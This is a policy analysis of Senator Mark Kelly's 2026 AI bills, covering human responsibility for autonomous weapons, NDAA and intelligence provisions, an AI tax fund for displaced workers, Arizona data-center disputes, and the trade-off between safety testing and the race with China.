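The main rules on autonomous weapons come from the Pentagon. Under Directive 3000.09, weapons must be designed to let their commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service explains that this does not mean manual control. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that a person may study the surroundings and decide to launch a weapon that then operates alone. Kelly told Marks much the same, complaining that the wording does not necessarily involve a person at the moment when a weapon selects or attacks a target.

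The directive also requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three to approve it before it enters service. Michael holds one of the posts responsible for the first approval. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need." A defense secretary can still loosen the directive, because Congress has so far mainly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, report each year on approvals, and, since the fiscal 2026 NDAA, notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days.

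Kelly's Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, which he introduced on 4 June 2026, would put a standard into law. The text, in the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability of a commander or operator to exercise "informed human agency" in three respects:

- to understand the context in which the weapon operates, through training and through design that supports oversight
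- to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, "when appropriate given system design"
- to ensure compliance with American and international law, including the rules of engagement

Weapons would have to give operators enough information to understand what the system is doing, and keep records of how it selected targets so that investigators could review an attack. These design rules would apply "to the maximum extent practicable".

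Under the bill's strictest rule, the Pentagon could not field a weapon able to select and attack targets without human supervision until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who runs its independent testing office, certified it. The bill has no waiver for urgent need. Testers would try to jam the weapon, feed it false signals and cut its communications, and they would test it again after any significant software update.

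It would also create a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, modeled on the reporting systems used in aviation. The Pentagon would have to log cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if it never fired. Aviation learns a great deal from near misses, as Kelly, a former test pilot, would know. Operators could report doubts about a system without fear of reprisal, and the defense committees would receive a classified briefing on the findings twice a year.

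The companion bill, the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness (WARP) Act, deals with what happens when AI stops working. Kelly's office argues in *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military* that China and Russia are trying to disrupt the systems American forces rely on. The bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects skills and readiness, identify the jobs in which people must keep those skills, and recommend changes to training. Tom Cotton, the Republican lead on the Chip Security Act, introduced the WARP Act with Kelly and said that America's advantage depends on using AI "as much as possible" and on being able to fight when it fails.

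Cotton's support shows that a senator can want as much military AI as possible and still worry about dependence on it. The WARP Act is also easier to support than the human responsibility bill, because it orders a study and doesn't restrict any weapons. Kelly's office called both measures bipartisan, but he introduced the human responsibility bill alone, and Suhas Subramanyam, who sponsored similar legislation in the House, is also a Democrat. The two bills complement each other, because an operator who no longer knows how to identify a target without AI is poorly placed to overrule a machine that has picked the wrong one.

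### A missile fired before the radar was on

At Brookings, Kelly illustrated his exception for speed with a memory of the 1991 Gulf War. American EA-6B or F-18 aircraft sometimes fired anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, over his head before the Iraqis had turned on the radar for their surface-to-air missiles. When a radar came on, the missile's electronics guided it to the target. Kelly said the military had "gone down this road already", though he did not call this AI.

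Whether Kelly's own bill would allow such a missile depends first on whether it counts as an autonomous weapon, which the bill defines as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further human intervention. A missile launched toward an area where some radar may come on seems to fit. If the crew fired at a particular known site, a lawyer could argue that the crew had selected the target and the missile merely found it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push for AI.

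Suppose it does count. The crew can meet the first part of the definition, because they are trained on the missile and know roughly where the enemy's radars and their own aircraft are. An air defense radar is a military target, so they can meet the legal part too, provided they have good reason to think no other radar in the area will attract the missile. Supervision is the difficulty, because if the crew cannot call the missile back after launch, nobody can intervene when it picks its target.

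The missile still meets the requirement, because the bill requires the ability to intervene only "when appropriate given system design", and this missile's design does not allow intervention. The separate protection for weapons that intercept incoming threats would not cover it, because a radar on the ground is not an incoming threat. A new missile of this type would probably also need a certificate from the testing office.

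This is a sensible result for an anti-radiation missile, which flies briefly and attacks one kind of object. But the same wording could cover a drone that circles a town for hours and chooses among vehicles by their appearance, if its maker built it without a radio link. The bill sets no limit on how long a weapon may search, over what area, or for what kinds of targets, and leaves those judgments to the testing office and to guidelines that the Pentagon would write. A person would have to be responsible for the attack but would not always have to approve the target, so the bill matches Kelly's exception for speed better than his phrase "human in the loop" and does not fully close the gap he described to Marks.

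### The provision in the defense bill

Trump took the opposite approach on 5 June, the day after Kelly introduced his bills. In a presidential memorandum, he told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, and review it every year after that.

The Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on 10 June, with language requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the language largely follows a bill from Coons and Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, and includes substantial portions of the Kelly and Subramanyam bill, though O'Shaughnessy and Oyer described it as Kelly's amendment. The Republican majority accepted the language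 into the base text.

The committee kept the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added much of what Kelly wanted, including means of intervention, records of target selection and the incident database. The draft also went beyond his bill. It would forbid using AI or autonomy for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon and ban using them to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported. The bill, which Republicans supported, therefore addressed two of Anthropic's concerns, although Arms Control Today found its surveillance language less specific than that in other Democratic proposals. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

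As a statute, the provision would outrank a directive, so a revised directive would have to meet the new standard, but Trump could still speed up deployment within it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer therefore somewhat overstated the provision's effect when they wrote that it would effectively override Trump's memorandum by keeping people in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The Senate draft does not mention the existing waiver, and Basumallik and colleagues think it unclear whether the waiver would survive. The House draft is looser. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the people who authorize, supervise and end a use of force.

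The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it for reasons unrelated to AI. He objected to its $1.15 trillion price and a lack of transparency, and complained that Trump had defied Congress by taking the country to war against Iran. "We cannot write them another blank check," he said. His provision stayed in the bill. It would rely on the administration to judge what is practicable and appropriate, although Kelly had voted against funding that administration partly because he did not trust it with a war.

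The bill then stalled in the Senate, where a motion to bring it to the floor on 14 July received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version eight days later by 216 to 212. In September the watchdog group POGO expected negotiators from the two chambers to work from the House bill and the Senate committee's draft. On 22 October, in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, Allison McManus was still urging Congress to include limits on military AI.

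As of early December 2026, the provision appears to still be a proposal, with no final NDAA to include it. The revised directive was due on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published it.

The Pentagon is building an organization to use these weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and the goal in a memo of 30 November is to have it operating by 1 October 2027. The command needs authority from Congress, and the Senate's draft NDAA would create a similar one. But according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command can therefore start without the NDAA, but Kelly's standard has no force until Congress passes it.

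### Oversight through the intelligence bill

Kelly also worked through the Intelligence Committee, which approved its fiscal 2027 authorization bill with four of his amendments on AI. The amendments would require spy agencies to report to Congress on new uses of AI they are considering. The Director of National Intelligence would review how AI contributes to choosing targets and whether the safety policies are adequate. Agencies would label anything an AI system produced, so that military users know to check it. A research agency would study attacks by one AI system on another and the risk that AI could accidentally escalate a conflict. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from the senator's office, describes these measures.

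An attack in Iran suggests why the labels could matter. A missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. Some people suspected Claude. The technology scholar Kevin Baker instead blamed the targeting program Maven Smart System and the officials behind it, because old information still marked the school as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. "People failed to update a database," he wrote, and others had built a system fast enough to make the mistake deadly. If Baker is right, requiring a person to approve each strike might not have saved the school, since that person would have seen the same outdated record. A label could have prompted someone to check the record, but only if the pace of the campaign left time.

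### Whether limits slow the United States down

Hegseth has made the most direct case against such limits. "Speed wins," he wrote in an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, adding that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If China lets its drones choose targets at machine speed while American drones wait for a person to decide, the American ones may lose. Kelly's forecast about adversaries strengthens this objection. Elham Tabassi, who interviewed him at Brookings, raised a version of it, saying that keeping a person in the loop could cancel the advantage of using AI.

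Kelly's reply is that the country can "continue to lead on AI and be smart about it". His bill would sacrifice little in the fastest kinds of combat, because it protects defensive interceptors designed for human supervision and makes an exception for weapons whose design leaves no room for intervention. The delay would come during testing, where a drone maker that often changes its software could wait for a new certificate after each significant change. Arms Control Today reports that the administration wants to cut the testing office's budget by two-thirds. With so few testers, safety checks could easily become the bottleneck that Hegseth fears, and Kelly's bill contains no money to prevent that.

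There is a military argument for accepting some delay. Zachary Burdette of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, said at the same Brookings event that AI models' capabilities have improved faster than their reliability, and that the models fail in unpredictable ways. He thought the military should learn to make better decisions with AI before it makes faster ones. A weapon that attacks the wrong target, or that an enemy can fool with false signals, is no advantage however quickly it acts. This argument supports Kelly's testing rules more than his claim about allies. Kelly gave no example of a country that cooperates more closely with the United States because of American standards for AI weapons.

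## Leading China while protecting workers and the public, April to December 2026

Kelly accepts that the United States may give up an advantage by showing restraint on weapons, but he has argued that in the economy it can protect people and stay ahead of China at the same time. During 2026 he also changed how he described what winning would mean.

At the American AI Festival, run by the group Seed AI, Kelly said that if America is going to lead, "we've got to invest in the people, workers, and systems" behind that lead. He applied this mainly to data centers, saying that companies draw up plans without asking anyone local and then give residents no real answers about their utility bills. He previewed a bill to bring developers and communities together at the start. Developers would make enforceable commitments to hire locally, pay for infrastructure and keep rates low in exchange for clear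 timelines. His office published excerpts in *At American AI Festival, Kelly Previews New Legislation*.

In the speech, Kelly also responded to people who think the race depends on speed. He said companies that want "to build faster" have to work with the town first, because a project that residents resent may never get built.

He was much more alarmed on 22 September, in a Senate speech that Blog for Arizona's *In a Senate Floor Speech, Arizona Senator Mark Kelly* (2026) quotes at length. He recalled flying the space shuttle, where a crew might face a cooling problem and an electrical failure while mission control contradicted their instruments. A crew in that position studies the data and listens to the alarms. He said people inside the AI industry were sounding the alarm, some of them warning that AI "will kill us all by the end of the decade". He also said that "nobody is steering the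 ship".

Kelly accused the White House of lobbying against regulation, and said President Trump had called Americans' fears a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He said Speaker Mike Johnson thought Congress was unqualified to write guardrails and wanted a summit at some point. Kelly had signed a strongly worded letter to six senior officials in August, but he said that when the master alarm is flashing, "you don't write a strongly worded letter".

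The bill he then announced would tax technology companies to pay for training and for support when people lose their jobs, but it would do nothing about his alarm over AI systems that their developers cannot control. "We don't have to choose between leading on innovation and protecting workers," he said. That may be true of workers, but it leaves open the harder question of whether the country can lead and keep AI safe.

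Kelly still wanted the United States to lead. In the same speech, he said the country "has to be" at the forefront of technology and called AI important to national security (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation*). But in *The AI Race America Needs to Win*, a TIME essay published on 4 December, he wrote that if there is a race, "the finish line must be creating economic opportunity for all Americans".

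In September 2025, Kelly described a race between countries and warned that China would lead if America did not. By the standard in TIME, however, the United States could have better models than China and still not have won if most of the gains went to a few companies. Workers' prosperity was now the goal, whereas at the festival he had presented investment in workers as a means to leadership. The new standard is easier to defend to voters worried about their jobs, but it gives less guidance when security and prosperity conflict, as they can over chip sales to China.

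### The Make AI Work for Americans Act

Kelly introduced the bill on 24 September 2026, a year after he first proposed the AI Horizon Fund. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), it would impose three new taxes on the largest technology companies, one on digital advertising revenue, one on AI use (measured by the data it generates), and one on the "excess profits" of AI firms. The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. A council of AI experts, including people from labor, higher education and workforce development, would oversee the fund.

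Part of the money would go to grants for paid service that leads to a career, in jobs that depend on human judgment, trust or physical presence. Some would support entrepreneurs and small businesses. The bill would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's wages for 26 weeks.

The benefits could become expensive. A worker who had earned $1,000 a week would get at least $750 a week, or $19,500 over the full period. Covering a million such workers would cost $19.5 billion, and covering 12 million would cost $234 billion. Existing unemployment insurance would pay part of that, but the $30 billion would not last long in a severe wave of job losses. Kelly's office did not immediately tell Roll Call how much the taxes would raise each year.

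Nobody knows whether such a wave is coming, as Kelly said at Brookings in March. He noted that rising productivity has historically created more jobs than it destroyed, and said that people who claim certainty about AI are "probably lying". But in the same answer he cited estimates of "12 million unemployed people" by about 2030, a number his roadmap had used for changes of occupation, not unemployment. *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI’s Impact* describes a bill he has since introduced with two Indiana Republicans, Jim Banks and Todd Young, to improve federal data on how AI affects jobs. Better data would help Congress decide how large the fund needs to be.

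Kelly also changed the taxes he proposed. The roadmap had suggested a levy on companies' large-scale use of power, water and land, which Roll Call's list of taxes does not include. The roadmap's levy on advertising profits became a tax on advertising revenue. This would raise money whether or not AI had made the advertising more profitable, which partly answers the objection that few companies were making profits from AI.

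It is unclear how much the fund would still do for the power grid. At Brookings, Kelly had presented it largely as a way to build electrical infrastructure without raising household bills. O'Sullivan reports that the companies' payments would go toward power and water as well as training, but the programs Roll Call describes are all for workers and small businesses.

None of the measures that Roll Call describes would require a developer to test a model, and none concerns China. However, the fund's purposes include "mitigating harms associated with increased adoption of artificial intelligence", which is broad enough to cover some safety work if the council wanted it.

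The bill had no cosponsors when Kelly introduced it. He had told the Brookings audience that acting had bipartisan support, but also that if NASA had worked by the Senate's rules, "the rocket ship would never leave the launchpad".

### Whether the taxes would weaken American companies

Critics argued against the fund before there was a bill. The Arizona columnist Robert Robb, in *Mark Kelly's government-heavy approach to AI*, wrote that any charge would work as an additional tax on AI developers. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, opposes excise taxes on AI. It says excise taxes, which apply to a particular good or activity, usually raise small and volatile sums. That would be a problem for a fund that has to pay unemployment benefits on time.

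Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* objects that AI companies already pay taxes like other businesses, which is only partly right. According to Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, but together they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Ramzanali cites calculations that Microsoft paid an effective federal rate of 2.4% and Amazon 1.4%, compared with the standard rate of 21%. These companies could afford to pay more, but some kinds of tax could still do harm.

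Kelly's three taxes would affect competition with China in different ways. The tax on excess profits would do the least damage, since a company losing money would owe nothing and a profitable one would have little reason to raise prices. The advertising tax would fall on companies such as Alphabet and Meta, which could respond by spending less on AI, but it would not make AI models more expensive to use.

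Only the tax on use could help Chinese developers. Even American companies with no profits would owe it, and they would probably pass some of it on to customers. Higher prices for American models would push foreign customers toward cheap Chinese ones, the shift that Kelly and four colleagues had warned of in August. If only the largest technology companies owe the tax, a business that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers might not pay it. It is hard to say how much this matters without knowing the rate. A very small tax would hardly change anyone's choice of model, but it would not raise much money either.

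The bill also measures use in an odd way. In an October 2026 post, the tax columnist Andrew Leahey noted a criticism that it puts a price on computational processing but defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of data. Ten kilobytes holds about 1,700 words of plain text, while a short video clip can take up 10 megabytes. If every unit carries the same tax, the tax on the clip would be a thousand times the tax on a 1,700-word legal memo, although the memo may have replaced more paid work. A model can also compute for hours and produce a one-line answer. The amount of data is a poor measure of how much processing a company did or how many workers it displaced, so taxing it is a poor way to charge companies for lost jobs.

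### Public consent and the Arizona data centers

Kelly's supporters think the more serious danger is that the public will turn against AI. Gina Raimondo, Commerce Secretary under President Biden, said, "We can't leave workers behind if we want to win the global AI competition." Sean O'Brien, the president of the Teamsters, said the bill took the approach needed to earn workers' trust. Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, agreed that AI companies should pay to fix the harm they cause. Kelly's office collected these statements in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

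Taxing AI is popular. Ramzanali cites one poll in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies, and another in which 69% of working-class voters wanted to tax large corporations that replace workers with AI. Both polls came from political groups, and neither is evidence that people would be more willing to use AI or live near a data center if the companies were taxed.

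Kelly's best evidence that consent matters comes from Arizona. At Brookings he described a company that arrived late in a desert community and asked for 250 megawatts of power and as much water as 50,000 homes use in a day. It had no good plan for supplying either, and the city council voted the data center down. Elsewhere, people objected to constant noise, which he put at 70 or 80 decibels a quarter of a mile away. Other Arizona communities have welcomed data centers because they had power and water to spare and the companies had built a relationship with them early enough.

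Public opposition can therefore stop construction, and a country that cannot build data centers will struggle to lead in AI. Kelly said that each of the two utilities serving greater Phoenix supplies about eight gigawatts, and that companies hoping to move there in the next five years want about eight more from each. If households pay for that expansion, he expects older people on fixed incomes to be hurt most, some of whom already die in the summer because they cannot afford air conditioning.

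However, the Arizona cases do not show that a federal tax would win people over. None of the communities Kelly described approved a data center because its owner paid into a national fund for workers. His evidence supports the bill he previewed at the festival much better, because that bill would make developers negotiate with the town where they want to build. Even so, the successful companies not only came early but also chose places with enough power and water, so it is hard to tell how much the early conversations contributed.

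Kelly thinks promises need to be enforceable. The Trump administration has addressed electricity prices through a pledge by large technology companies to supply power for their own data centers. *Kelly Outlines His Vision For AI Regulation* (Urbach, 2026) reports that Kelly called it a "handshake deal". Households benefit without a new tax if the companies keep their word, but a binding local agreement would give a town a remedy if they did not.

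Kelly's claim that the country can both lead China and protect workers is reasonable, provided the money to protect them comes mainly from profits. A heavy tax on AI use would make the claim less convincing.

### Safety and the pace of development

Safety is harder because testing takes time. A developer that thinks a Chinese competitor is close behind has a reason to test a model less than it would like. Other American developers create the same pressure.

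If a law of the kind Kelly wants required every American company to run the same tests on its frontier models, none would lose customers to an American rival that skipped them. Chinese companies would still be free to release their models sooner.

How much testing would set the United States back depends on how long the tests take and how large the American lead is. If every new model had to wait a month, the United States would lose about a month of its lead once. The loss would not grow with each release as long as developers kept working on the next model during the wait. Losing a month would matter much more to a country that is two months ahead than to one that is a year ahead. Kelly's roadmap described an "early and commanding lead", but the letter he signed in August 2026 said that Chinese models were rapidly closing the gap. If the letter is right, the testing he wants would now use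 up a larger share of the American lead.

An indefinite delay would be harder to accept than a fixed one. If tests revealed a danger that nobody knew how to fix, the developer would have to hold the model back while Chinese companies carried on. Kelly does not seem to have said what he would do then. His argument that careful testing does not hinder innovation is often true of aircraft, because a crash can set a program back for years. It applies less well to AI, because a rival can gain more from a delay than it usually would when NASA postpones a launch over an instrument fault.

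Kelly's position on weapons suggests that he might accept a smaller lead over China in exchange for models that people can control, but he has not clearly extended his argument that far.

The administration has weighed the risks differently. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth viewed moving too slowly on military AI as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment," and Trump has preferred voluntary reviews of new civilian models to mandatory ones. People who hold this view see a Chinese lead as the safety problem, because China would then decide how the most powerful systems behave. Kelly shares some of that concern and also wants the United States to write the rules first, but he thinks it needs binding rules at home before it can.

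In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. According to Roll Call, the government would end up with half of each company, and a national wealth fund would use the holdings to pay dividends to taxpayers and to finance health care, education and housing. The government would also get voting shares, which it could in principle use to make a company slow down. Kelly's fund would collect money and leave decisions about pace to the companies and to whatever testing law Congress passed. Both funds would depend on the AI industry doing well, so neither sponsor would find it easy to support a long pause. Sanders's bill had no cosponsors in September either.

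### The letter on talks with China

Another group of senators tried to reduce the pressure from China through diplomacy. On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping, Maria Cantwell of Washington and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on frontier models. They wanted the two governments to discuss standards for developing and testing models, human control of autonomous systems, and technical ways to verify each side's compliance. They wrote that protecting American "safety and leadership" would require cooperation with many countries, beginning with China. The text is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

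It is unclear whether Kelly signed the letter, and he does not seem to have called for such talks in his own speeches. But the proposal would help with the problem his domestic program leaves unsolved. If Chinese developers had to run comparable tests, American developers could spend longer on theirs without falling behind.

The difficulty is making sure that China complies. A government can watch for a missile test from space, but it cannot easily see what a data center is computing, and a country that cheated could gain months on one that complied. The Chip Security Act, which Kelly cosponsored, might help a little, because inspectors could use its location checks to monitor an agreement as well as to catch smugglers, though the checks would not cover Chinese-made chips.
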